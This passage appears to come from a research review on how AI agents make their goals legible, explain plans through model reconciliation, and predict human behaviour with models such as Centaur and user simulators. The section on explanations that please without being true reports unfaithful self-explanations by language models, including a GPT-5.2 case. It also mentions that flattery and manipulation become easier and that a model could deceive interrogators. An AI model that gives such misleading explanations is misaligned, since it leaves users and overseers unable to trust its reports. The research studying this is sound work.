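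Legible behaviour can help software agents work together too. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025), teams of simulated agents collected food items in an order that the followers had to infer from their leader's behaviour. Teams with a legible leader needed significantly fewer steps than teams whose leader took the most efficient route, and the advantage tended to grow in larger environments. The followers were programs designed to make such inferences, so we cannot tell from this result how well people would understand such a leader.

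### From movements to plans

An agent can also make a plan legible by choosing which actions to take, or in what order. Suppose the calendar assistant has to move three meetings to clear the laboratory head's Friday morning for writing. If it first moves a call that clashes with a student's visit, the head may think it is only resolving the clash. If it first moves a meeting that clashes with nothing, she has more reason to suspect that it is clearing the morning. The clearer order takes no extra work, because the assistant makes the same three changes either way.

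In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) calculate legibility for plans much as Dragan and Srinivasa do for paths. For each possible goal, they divide the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the actions seen so far. This ratio is 1 if the agent has wasted no effort on the way to that goal, and lower if it has. They use the noisy-rationality formula to turn these ratios into probabilities. In simulations, legible plans generally had higher costs, and legibility could be improved much less in some tasks than in others.

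Persiani and Hellström also point out that the agent has to calculate all this using the observer's model of the agent. With a robot arm, we can often reasonably assume that both sides see the same space and the same straight lines. With plans, the observer may be wrong about which actions are possible or how much effort they take, so even a plan for a goal she knows can puzzle her.

Explicable behaviour is behaviour that fits the person's own picture of what the agent can and should do. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has difficulty moving around, breaking the bulbs might be its cheapest option, but the people in the room would be baffled. The robot should therefore choose the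 plan that minimises:

cost of the plan to the robot + α × distance between the plan and what the person expects

The constant α determines how much extra effort the robot will make to meet expectations. Suppose a robot is building a tower from blocks that look alike, though one is heavy. A plan that avoids lifting the heavy block takes 6 units of effort but differs by 4 steps from what an onlooker expects. A plan that lifts it takes 9 units and matches her expectations exactly. Adding α for each step of difference gives totals of 6 + 4α and 9, so the robot should lift the heavy block if α is greater than 0.75.

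The planner has to consult both models, because the expected plan may be impossible for the robot. For example, debris may block the route that the search-and-rescue commander has in mind. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati therefore require an explicable plan to be one that the robot can carry out and whose cost in the person's model is close to the lowest possible. If no such plan exists, or if its cost would be too high, the robot can explain its own plan instead.

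Finding explicable plans is harder than finding low-cost ones. Each extra action adds to a plan's cost, but it can move the plan closer to or further from what the person expects. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and only then switches on its left indicator. The first two actions make sense, but signalling after parking makes the plan less explicable. A planner that stops at the first solution it finds may therefore miss a more explicable one, so their algorithm keeps searching until it has considered every plan below a cost limit.

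Zhang and colleagues tested explicable planning with a robot that built towers from light and heavy blocks. They did not know how people modelled the robot, so they trained a statistical model to predict how a person would label each of its actions. People labelled an action "building tower" if it seemed to help build the tower, and left it unlabelled if it seemed pointless. A plan's explicability was the share of its actions that had a label.

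Thirteen people then watched videos of two plans for each of eight towers and labelled the actions themselves. Explicability averaged 0.98 for the plans that took expectations into account and 0.78 for the most efficient plans. Participants also rated the plans that took expectations into account as easier to understand, at 9.65 out of 10 compared with 6.92. The researchers had chosen towers for which the most efficient plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller across a robot's ordinary work. The participants only watched, so the study does not show that explicable plans would have helped them with a task.

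An agent can act as people expect and still leave them unsure what it will do next. If a robot can cross a room by several equally short routes, each may be explicable, but an observer won't know which one it will take. Sreedharan and colleagues call a plan "predictable" if its first steps leave few ways to finish it. An agent can achieve this by first making the choices that rule out the most alternatives.

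### When observers expect different things

All these methods need to know what the observer expects, and the HERB study shows how difficult this can be. Dragan and Srinivasa had assumed that people would expect the robot to reach straight for the object. To find out why this was wrong, they asked five more people to describe the movement they expected, and got five different answers:

- The hand would come in from the right, because it was so large that it might knock over the other object.
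- The hand would come in from the right, because a robot would be more careful than a person.
- The arm would move one joint at a time, in two straight lines.
- The hand would grasp the object from above.
- The hand would push against the other object for support.

No single movement could have matched all of these expectations. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan considers two solutions. One is to have each observer demonstrate how she thinks the robot should move, and to infer the cost function from her demonstrations. This is practical for simple movements but intractable for an arm with many joints, where the robot has to adapt individual demonstrations instead. The other is to let people get used to the robot's movements until they expect them. Early results suggested that this helps only to a limited extent, and least when the movements seem unnatural.

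The problem is more serious for plans than for movements. Most people expect a moving object to take a fairly direct path, but Sreedharan and colleagues note that tasks have no such simple default expectation. Established routines can provide one in homes and factories. The calendar assistant would have to learn what the laboratory head believes about it, for instance that it never moves a student meeting. Another user might believe the opposite.

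Legibility may be less sensitive to these differences than predictability is. HERB's legible movements helped people identify its goal even though the researchers had misjudged what people expected. One likely reason is that a predictable movement has to match what the observer expects, whereas a legible one only has to make the right goal look more plausible than the alternatives. If the robot's hand swings to the right, most people will probably guess that it is reaching for the object on the right, even if they disagree about how it should have reached.

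## How can an agent choose an explanation that a particular person will understand?

An agent that does something unexpected can explain itself. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that people ask for explanations when someone's behaviour doesn't match their model of that person. Even correct behaviour can be surprising, as when a toddler makes the best possible chess move. People need fewer explanations as they get to know a partner and ask for fewer as they come to trust them.

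If this is right, a good explanation depends on what the listener already believes. A doctor describes a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague. Sreedharan and colleagues list five requirements:

- **Comprehensible.** The listener understands the terms and doesn't have to work out too much for herself.
- **Customised.** It is at the right level for this listener.
- **Communicable.** The agent can convey it easily.
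- **Sound.** It is the real reason for the decision, so the decision would change if the reason no longer held. If a bank's system refuses a loan because the applicant has no collateral, it should reverse the decision when she provides some.
- **Satisfactory.** The listener is content with it.

Satisfaction can conflict with soundness, because people may be content with a misleading explanation that matches what they wanted to hear.

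### Model reconciliation

Earlier planning programs explained their decisions only in terms of their own models. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, called this a soliloquy. They proposed that the agent instead correct the person's model until the agent's plan makes sense to her, which they called model reconciliation.

The agent compares its own model of the task (Mᴿ) with its estimate of the person's version of that model (Mᴿₕ). Each model lists the starting situation, the goal, and what every action requires, changes and costs. The agent then takes four steps.

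1. It finds the best plan in its own model.
2. It lists every difference between the two models.
3. It corrects one difference in its copy of the person's model and works out which plan would now look best to her.
4. If no plan looks better than its own, that correction is the explanation. If no single correction is enough, it tries pairs, then sets of three, and so on. The first explanation it finds is therefore also the smallest.

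Suppose a search-and-rescue robot has to reach an injured person. The main corridor would take 4 minutes, a service passage 6, and an outer route 9. The robot takes the outer route, which puzzles its commander because her map is wrong in four places.

| | The commander believes | The robot knows |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | It is clear | Rubble blocks it |
| Door to the service passage | It is locked | It is unlocked |
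| Floor of the service passage | It is intact | It has collapsed |
| Lift in another wing | It works | It is broken |

If the robot tells her only about the door, the floor or the lift, she will still think the main corridor is best. If it tells her about the rubble, she will conclude that the outer route is the only one left, because she thinks the service door is locked. So the smallest explanation is that rubble blocks the main corridor.

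Four differences can form 16 sets of corrections, and 20 can form more than a million. The agent has to solve a planning problem for each set it checks. To save time, it can start with differences that affect either its own plan or the plan the person currently expects. In this example, it would try the rubble first and would not need to consider the lift.

### Complete, minimal and later-proof explanations

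An explanation is complete if it makes the agent's plan look at least as good as any other. The fact about the rubble is a complete explanation, and no shorter one would be. But it will fail if a colleague later tells the commander that the service door is unlocked, because the passage will then look like a 6-minute route and the robot's 9-minute route will seem like a mistake again.

A monotonic explanation stays complete no matter what else the person learns about the agent's model. Here the robot would have to mention both the rubble and the collapsed floor. The table compares these explanations with two simpler kinds.

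| Kind of explanation | What the robot tells her | Does its plan look best now? | Will it still look best if she learns more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections about the plan's own steps | Nothing, because she is right about the outer route | No | No |
| Smallest complete explanation | Rubble | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Smallest monotonic explanation | Rubble, floor | Yes | Yes |
| Every difference | Rubble, door, floor, lift | Yes | Yes |

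The smallest complete explanation suits a single encounter over a poor radio link, while a monotonic explanation is more useful to people who will work with the robot for a long time.

An agent can't always start with the smallest explanation and add to it later. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. If someone wonders why Fetch tucks in its arm, the smallest explanation is that it has to do so before moving. But if she later learns that it also has to crouch, she will expect a separate crouching step. The smallest monotonic explanation, meaning the smallest one that stays valid whatever she learns later, consists of two other facts: Fetch must crouch before it moves, and tucking in its arm makes it crouch.

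There may also be several smallest explanations. If rubble blocked the corridor in two places, the robot could mention either. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites research in which users valued equivalent explanations differently, so an agent needs more than length to choose between them. The person's question can help it choose. If they ask why the agent rejected a particular plan, it only has to show that its own plan is at least as good.

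All this assumes that the agent knows what the person believes. If it is unsure whether she holds each of four beliefs, she could have any of 16 models. Chakraborti and colleagues describe how to find one explanation that works for all 16, and the same method can produce one explanation for several listeners. But that explanation may include things the person already knows. The agent can avoid this by first asking her what she knows. If she already knows that a path has collapsed, the agent may not have to explain anything.

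### Do people explain plans this way?

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas with maps of a damaged building. In the first study, 22 people explained 12 routes to a teammate with an out-of-date map by marking corrections on it. Twelve of them had to show that each route was possible and the best available, and they most often marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations used the fewest corrections that would show this. Participants were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the route's efficiency with that of an alternative.

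In the second study, 27 people took the commander's role and judged whether a robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and gave up 5 for an explanation. Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. They could also tell when an explanation showed only that a route was possible, not that it was the best.

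These results show that people can use map corrections, but the researchers gave participants the incorrect maps, so the robot knew exactly what each person believed. It would normally have to estimate this. The study compared only different sets of corrections, so we can't tell whether another style of explanation would have worked better.

### Explaining an odd plan or adopting an expected one

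The agent can avoid explaining itself by choosing an explicable plan, one that fits the person's expectations. In the second study, people asked for explanations much less often when the robot did this, but still asked about a third of the time. Their caution was reasonable, because spending points on an explanation was worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct judgement by just over 7 percentage points. The researchers had also warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, although every route was possible.

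Explicable plans cost the robot more. The study reports these averages:

| Robot's choice | Corrections to explain | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Its own best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| The plan the person expects | 0 | 16 |

Chakraborti and colleagues' planner chooses between such options by minimising:

number of corrections + w × extra cost of the plan to the agent

The constant w sets how much weight the agent gives to extra cost. The plan must also look best to the person once she has heard the corrections. If a single task offered the three options in the table, their totals would be 2.5, 1 + 3w and 10.5w. The agent should do what the person expects if w is below about 0.13, compromise if w is between 0.13 and 0.5, and explain its own best plan if w is higher.

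Even the feasible plan closest to what a person expects sometimes needs some explanation. In one demonstration, rubble blocked the path the commander expected the robot to take. The robot could clear another passage and give the commander one correction, or take its most efficient route and give three.

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that an agent can also explain partly through its actions. Someone about to use an unfamiliar skill may find it easier to demonstrate the skill than to describe it. If a robot drives through a corridor that its commander thought impassable, she can work out that the way is clear. An explanation given after the event can therefore be shorter than one given before it.

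### Language models that teach people about themselves

A planning program can compare its model with the person's model, one fact at a time. Language models don't usually make decisions from a list of facts, but they can hold a conversation, notice what confuses someone and try explaining it again.

Interpretability researchers usually inspect a model's internal workings. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose agentic interpretability, in which the model helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation. The model works out what she knows and misunderstands, and uses this to decide what to explain next, sometimes without being asked.

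For example, the laboratory head might ask her calendar assistant why it moved a student meeting. The assistant could work out that she thinks it never moves student meetings, and tell her that it does so when the student has no deadline that week. It could then describe a new clash and ask her what she expects it to do. If she predicts wrongly, the assistant can use her answer to work out what it still has to explain.

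Kim and colleagues argue that a model without a representation of the user has to guess what she needs or explain everything at length. She would have to keep repeating, for instance, that she knows nothing about string theory. They also hope models could teach people ideas no human has had. A chess program could identify that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and set her puzzles just beyond what she can manage alone.

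One proposal is to judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict what the model will do in new cases. This is hard to test fairly because the person's replies shape the explanation and no two conversations are the same. The model may also be unable to explain itself, just as fluent speakers of a language often can't state its grammatical rules. The proposal includes no experiments, so the evidence has to come from other work.

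### Do explanations help people predict a model?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two ways to test whether people understand an explanation. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's answer. In counterfactual simulation, they see a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question.

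In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a counterfactual test with 28 people and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Participants saw the model's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

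The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme of free or cheap school lunches for eligible students, and a participant used this to predict an answer about guaranteed lunches. Other explanations were convincing but didn't determine the next answer, and led some people to abandon a correct prediction.

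Hong and Roth also had two language models make the same kind of predictions. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. On the questions people had answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as inexpensive stand-ins for people when developing agentic interpretability. Judging by these results, such tests could greatly overstate how much people learn.

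People can predict an algorithm's behaviour well once they understand it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski et al., 2026) found that participants with a fully correct mental model made the right prediction 97.5% of the time. But only 133 of 1,250 participants had a mental model that matched the algorithm closely or completely. Forming the right model was harder than using it, which supports the idea that an agent should look for what the particular listener misunderstands.

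Explanations can correct a specific misunderstanding. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) had 120 people imagine being a driver who had misunderstood the car's behaviour. Those who received an explanation based on the car's own processing agreed with the driver's mistaken view significantly less than those who received a generic one (3.37 compared with 5.46). The study measured what people believed about the car, and a better general understanding doesn't guarantee better predictions. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024), a display of a game-playing agent's top five moves improved some participants' understanding of how the agent worked, but sometimes made them worse at predicting its next move, apparently because they followed the display too closely.

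It is harder to say how much it helps to fit an explanation to its listener. The map study used fitted explanations but didn't compare them with unfitted ones, and Hong and Roth didn't fit theirs to individual participants. The card-sorting program described in an earlier section adapted its feedback to its teacher, but that study tested how well people taught the program rather than how well they could predict it.

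### When an explanation pleases without being true

An agent that knows what a listener believes can also work out what she would like to hear, which makes flattery and manipulation easier. Sreedharan and colleagues warn against training systems to give whatever explanations make users happy, because a language model could produce plausible reasons that have nothing to do with its decision. People also don't always prefer the explanations that help them most. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), participants preferred styles of explanation that led to worse results on the task.

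Model reconciliation guards against this by requiring every correction to bring the person's model closer to the agent's own. The agent therefore can't say anything it believes to be false, though it may be mistaken. Chakraborti and colleagues note that without this rule the same search could produce deliberate lies. Even with the rule, the agent chooses which truths to mention. The commander who hears only about the rubble still wrongly believes that the service door is locked, and the robot's explanation works partly because of that belief.

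Language models have no such safeguard. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out factors that influenced its answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a hidden cue that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions the cue.

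*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of an unfaithful explanation from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The model had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. Someone who had believed its explanation would have expected it to drive straight on again.

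However, Mayne and colleagues argue that such failures don't make explanations worthless. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Five other language models predicted each model's second answer, with and without its explanation of the first. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

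gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so explanations helped with every model. They helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6%, and most with diabetes diagnosis, where it was 43%. But about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them.

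The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful, which suggests that it has some information about itself that other models lack. But the replacements still achieved 88% to 95% of the gain, depending on the model family, so most of the benefit seems to come from having any sensible reason for the answer rather than from the model's self-knowledge. The predictors were language models, so people might benefit less, as they did in Hong and Roth's study.

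One way to check whether an explanation is sound is to change the stated reason and see whether the decision changes. The laboratory head could ask her assistant what it would have done if the student had had a deadline, but that answer could be unfaithful too. She would learn more by giving the assistant a real or simulated calendar with the deadline added. Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could also train models to give explanations that make their behaviour easier to predict. This would be a better target than users' confidence, which rose sharply in Hong and Roth's study while accuracy barely changed.

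None of these tests gave the models a clear reason to hide how they made decisions. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may be the wrong tool for understanding a model that is trying to deceive people, and that inspecting its internal workings may suit high-stakes uses better. They also suggest combining the two, with researchers questioning a model while they alter parts of its internal processing. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with those changes.

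## How are models of human behaviour built, and how well do they predict?

An agent that explains itself, signals its goal or plans around a person it works with needs to estimate what that person will think or do. Engineers can base this estimate on a theory of how people choose, records of what people have done, or a language model trained on human writing.

| Basis of the model | What goes in | What comes out | Typical failure |
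|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | The options and what each is worth to the person | A probability for each option | People depart from the theory in systematic ways |
| Recorded behaviour | Many choices that people made in one task | A probability for each possible next choice in that task | It needs a lot of data and often works poorly in other tasks |
| Language model | A written account of the task, the person and what she has done so far | A choice, an answer or a whole conversation | Its behaviour is plausible but differs from the person's |

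Ho and Griffiths argue that a useful model must be accurate (it predicts well in a given situation) and generalisable (engineers can apply it to new situations). Researchers have tended to improve one while weakening the other. Early theories assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected value to them. Engineers can apply this assumption to any situation if they know how much a person values each outcome, but it is false. From the 1970s, psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented many of the shortcuts people use and the errors these cause. Their findings can improve predictions in the situations they studied, but it is hard to know which shortcut someone will use in a new situation.

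### Repairing theories of choice

Noisy rationality applies to any situation, but it predicts badly when some options are similar. Suppose the laboratory head would be equally happy to spend Tuesday at ten writing or meeting a student. The formula gives each a probability of 50%. If three students could come at that time, and she would be equally happy to meet any of them, the formula counts four equally good options and gives writing only 25%, even though she wants to write just as much as before.

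This flaw matters most for movement, where paths blend into one another. A path that squeezes between two obstacles has few close neighbours, while a path across open floor has a great many, so the formula makes open floor look more popular than it is. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each option's weight by how much it resembles all the options, including itself:

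P(option) ∝ exp(value of the option) ÷ total similarity to all options

Similarity is highest for options with identical features and falls towards zero as their features become more different. Suppose identical options have a similarity of 1, and writing has nothing in common with meeting a student. If the three student meetings are identical, each has a total similarity of 3 and a third of its former weight, so the probability of writing returns to 50%. If each pair of meetings has a similarity of 0.5 instead, each meeting has a total of 2, and the probability of writing is 40%.

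Bobu and colleagues tested LESS by asking people to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of people went left. Another 37 people chose between the same left-hand route and three similar routes on the right. The usual formula predicted that 23% of them would go left, while LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differed significantly from the usual formula's prediction (p < .05) but not from LESS's (p = .4).

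The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest real drop. A drop is also plausible because the researchers' prediction treated the three right-hand routes as identical, although people could see differences between them. LESS can allow for partial similarity, but someone has to decide which features matter and how close two options must be to count as similar.

LESS still treats the remaining errors as noise. Resource rationality, a theory that Ho and Griffiths review, tries to explain why people make particular errors. It assumes that thinking has a cost, and that people use the way of deciding that is best once they have paid that cost:

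worth of a way of deciding = expected value of the choice it leads to − cost of the thinking

Suppose the laboratory head has five invitations for the same hour. If she reads them all carefully, she will find a meeting worth 10, minus 3 for the effort. If she only looks at who sent them, she will find one worth 8 on average, minus 0.5 for the effort. Reading has a net value of 7 and skimming 7.5, so she skims. If the meetings mattered twice as much, the net values would be 17 for reading and 15.5 for skimming, so she would read. The theory can therefore predict when she will use a shortcut, which a list of known biases can't.

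Researchers have explained several familiar habits in this way. People focus heavily on extreme outcomes when they weigh up a risk. If they have time to imagine only a few outcomes, this focus biases their estimates but makes them less erratic. In another study, people chose between three snacks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and they looked longer at the snacks they liked more. The researchers assumed that each moment of looking gives a rough estimate of how good a snack is, and calculated when it is worth looking again. The best strategy was to spend more time on the snacks most likely to be the best, since those matter most to the final choice.

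An assistant could use a model like this to predict how long someone will take to make a decision and what information she will look at first. But the designer has to specify which mental resources are scarce and how heavily to weigh their use, and if those assumptions are wrong, the predictions will be too.

### How much data can replace a theory?

An alternative is behaviour cloning, which learns from recorded choices. Research on gambling shows how much data this can take. In a 2015 competition, entrants received 90 pairs of gambles and the proportion of people who chose each gamble, then predicted the choices for new pairs. Models from psychology and economics tended to beat standard machine learning, and the winner combined several known shortcuts. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better than the psychological theories.

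Researchers then collected choices for more than 10,000 pairs. With all this data, a neural network with no built-in theory predicted people's choices better than any existing theory. However, a model that mixed the classic theories did equally well and became accurate with much less data. A good theory can therefore make up for a shortage of data. This matters for personal assistants, because the one in the first section's calendar test saw only 104 decisions by each user in a year.

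A trained model can also help improve a theory. One group started with more than 10 million answers to questions about which pedestrians a self-driving car should hit if it could not avoid a collision. They trained a neural network to predict the answers and looked for cases where it did better than a simpler model. They then added the missing features to the simpler model until the two performed similarly, which gave them a model that people could read.

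### Centaur

Theories need someone to specify the options and their values, and cloned models usually work in only one task. A language model can read a description of almost any task, so researchers have tried to turn one into a general predictor of human choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents one such model, called Centaur.

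The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and collected data from 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices. The experiments covered gambling, memory, learning and planning, among other things. The researchers wrote out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and chose, and what happened next, and called the collection Psych-101. They then trained Llama further to predict the choices but not the rest of the text. This training took about five days on a single processor and adjusted only newly added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original model's size.

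The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that differed from its training data:

- **A new cover story.** Centaur had seen a planning task about spaceships that search planets for treasure. The new version was about magic carpets.
- **An extra option.** It had seen a task in which people learn which of two options pays better. The new version had three.
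- **A new subject.** It had seen no experiments on logical reasoning. The new one used questions based on a law school admission test.

The score is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. Lower is better. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the number of possible answers varies between rows.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
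|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Extra option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means giving a typical choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for a score of 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, though the comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit such models to each individual and test them on that person's later choices. In this comparison, the models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to.

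### Does Centaur pay attention to the task?

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur never faced severe tests and that it behaves absurdly in some conditions because it lacks basic human limits. The paper also argues that even successful prediction would not explain human thinking. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, similarly describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. He adds that its creators first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, then toned down that claim when they published it.

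The lack of an explanation matters more to psychologists than to engineers, who may only need good predictions. But engineers should worry that Centaur lacks some human limits. Critics told Science (2025) that it could recall far more digits than people can and had superhuman reaction times. An agent that relied on it might overestimate how much someone can remember and give them too many instructions at once.

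Another worry is that Centaur may ignore the task and look for patterns in the person's previous choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this at Zhejiang University with the four tasks in which Centaur predicted people best. They changed its input in three ways:

1. They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the person saw, chose and received.
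2. They deleted everything except the choices themselves.
3. They replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J".

The misleading order was to choose option J, although Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gave it as "Please choose option A". A model that followed the order would have predicted J every time and done very badly, but Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. It also did so when the instructions were missing. When given only the choices, it beat them on two of the four.

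Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions. The misleading instruction is weak evidence for this, because Centaur is meant to predict what a person will do. The text still showed that the person had often pressed other keys, so it was reasonable to infer that she was not following the instruction. The test with only the choices is stronger evidence. People tend to repeat or alternate their answers, and a model can use these patterns to predict choices without any information about what the choices mean. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) also attributes much of Centaur's advantage to such patterns.

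However, Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it must have used some of the other information. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller language models on the same data. They then replaced the details of what people saw and what happened after each choice with generic placeholders, but kept the text's format and the full history of choices. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of the information that the models had learned, and their predictions fell below chance. Models trained like Centaur can therefore depend heavily on the content of a task, although this does not rule out shortcuts in Centaur itself.

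Live Science asked Centaur's creators about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response by publication. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who worked on neither study, told the site that four tasks were too few to refute the whole approach but enough to shift the burden of proof.

Oh and Gobet's results on new experiments matter more for AI agents than their results on familiar ones, because people mostly use agents outside psychological experiments. On new people in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur. All 14 of their models also beat the best language model that had not been trained on human choices, but only three did so on 18 experiments from outside the training data. Larger models did better on the new experiments, but training on millions of human choices did not guarantee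 better predictions there.

### Predicting the next choice is easier than acting like a person

A model can predict each of a person's choices well and still behave nothing like that person when run on its own. Namazova and colleagues give the example of a game with two options, where one pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the odds swap without warning. Most people notice after a few rounds and switch options.

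Suppose someone chooses the left option for 55 rounds and then the right one for 45. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice is wrong only once after the first round, when she switches. But if the same model has to play the game itself, it repeats its own first choice for all 100 rounds, even after the odds change. Its predictions were accurate because it was given her real choices, so it didn't have to work out when to switch.

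Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Centaur. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama, although those choices came from a standard learning model rather than from real people. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted less clearly, and in some runs it never switched. In another of their tasks, people can choose freely either once or six times. People explore more when they have six choices, because they can use what they learn. Centaur did not show this difference when it played by itself.

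Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on the same task and reported that it played much like people. Its average score was 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored about as much as they did. The two teams measured different things, and a model can match people's average score without changing its behaviour for the same reasons they do.

Which ability matters depends on how an agent uses the model. The calendar assistant sees each of the laboratory head's real decisions before it has to predict the next one. But if its developers want it to practise for a simulated year, the model has to generate all of her decisions, and any error can affect the rest of the simulation.

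### Testing simulated users against real ones

Developers now often train or test agents using language models that stand in for people, called user simulators. Making a simulator sound like a customer is easy. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, asked whether simulators also make decisions like customers. Most earlier tests had compared simulators with paid volunteers who were given a goal, such as booking a certain flight, and so never had to decide whether they wanted it.

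Chen used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid. At several points in each sampled conversation, he gave the simulator the conversation so far and had it write the customer's next message. Another language model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

The simulated messages were too keen by an average of only 0.09 points for customers who eventually paid, but by 0.40 points for those who did not. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and weighed up the purchase in 21.9%. Their simulated versions resisted in only 13.5% and weighed up the purchase in 40.1%, asking about the price where the real people had said they were busy and stopped replying.

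Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut its overall error to about a fifth. But the difference between the two groups barely changed, because the simulator also became too reluctant when it played people who went on to buy. An overall average would have hidden this. The ratings also came from a language model, though a model from another family gave similar results.

These errors could make a pushy sales agent look better than it is. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered buying 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. Chen attributes this to developers training language models to be helpful and engaged, which gives the models little practice at losing interest. This is plausible, and Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Centaur's creators in which such training made several families of models less like people.

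Simulating a particular person is harder still. In *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 80 people traded American shares with virtual money at real market prices. After the market closed each day, seven language models used each person's profile, holdings and recent activity, along with market news, to predict what that person would do the next day.

People made no trades on 75% of days, so always predicting "no trade" would be right 75% of the time. The best language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 79.2% of the time. A simple rule that assumed people would continue their recent pattern was right 79.8% of the time, and no language model reliably beat it. GPT-5.6 Sol identified 35% of the days when people traded, compared with 52% for the rule.

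The language models were not much better at predicting what people would trade. On days when someone bought shares, the best model's top five suggestions included at least one of that person's purchases only 41% of the time. Withholding recent trades lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy at predicting whether someone would trade by 23 percentage points, while withholding the long-term profile lowered it by 0.2 points. Most of its success therefore came from recent trades, which the simple rule also used.

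He et al. also asked each person to rate one of the model's explanations. The explanations averaged 3.4 out of 5 for describing the person's general investment strategy, but only 2.4 for describing their reasons for the specific decision.

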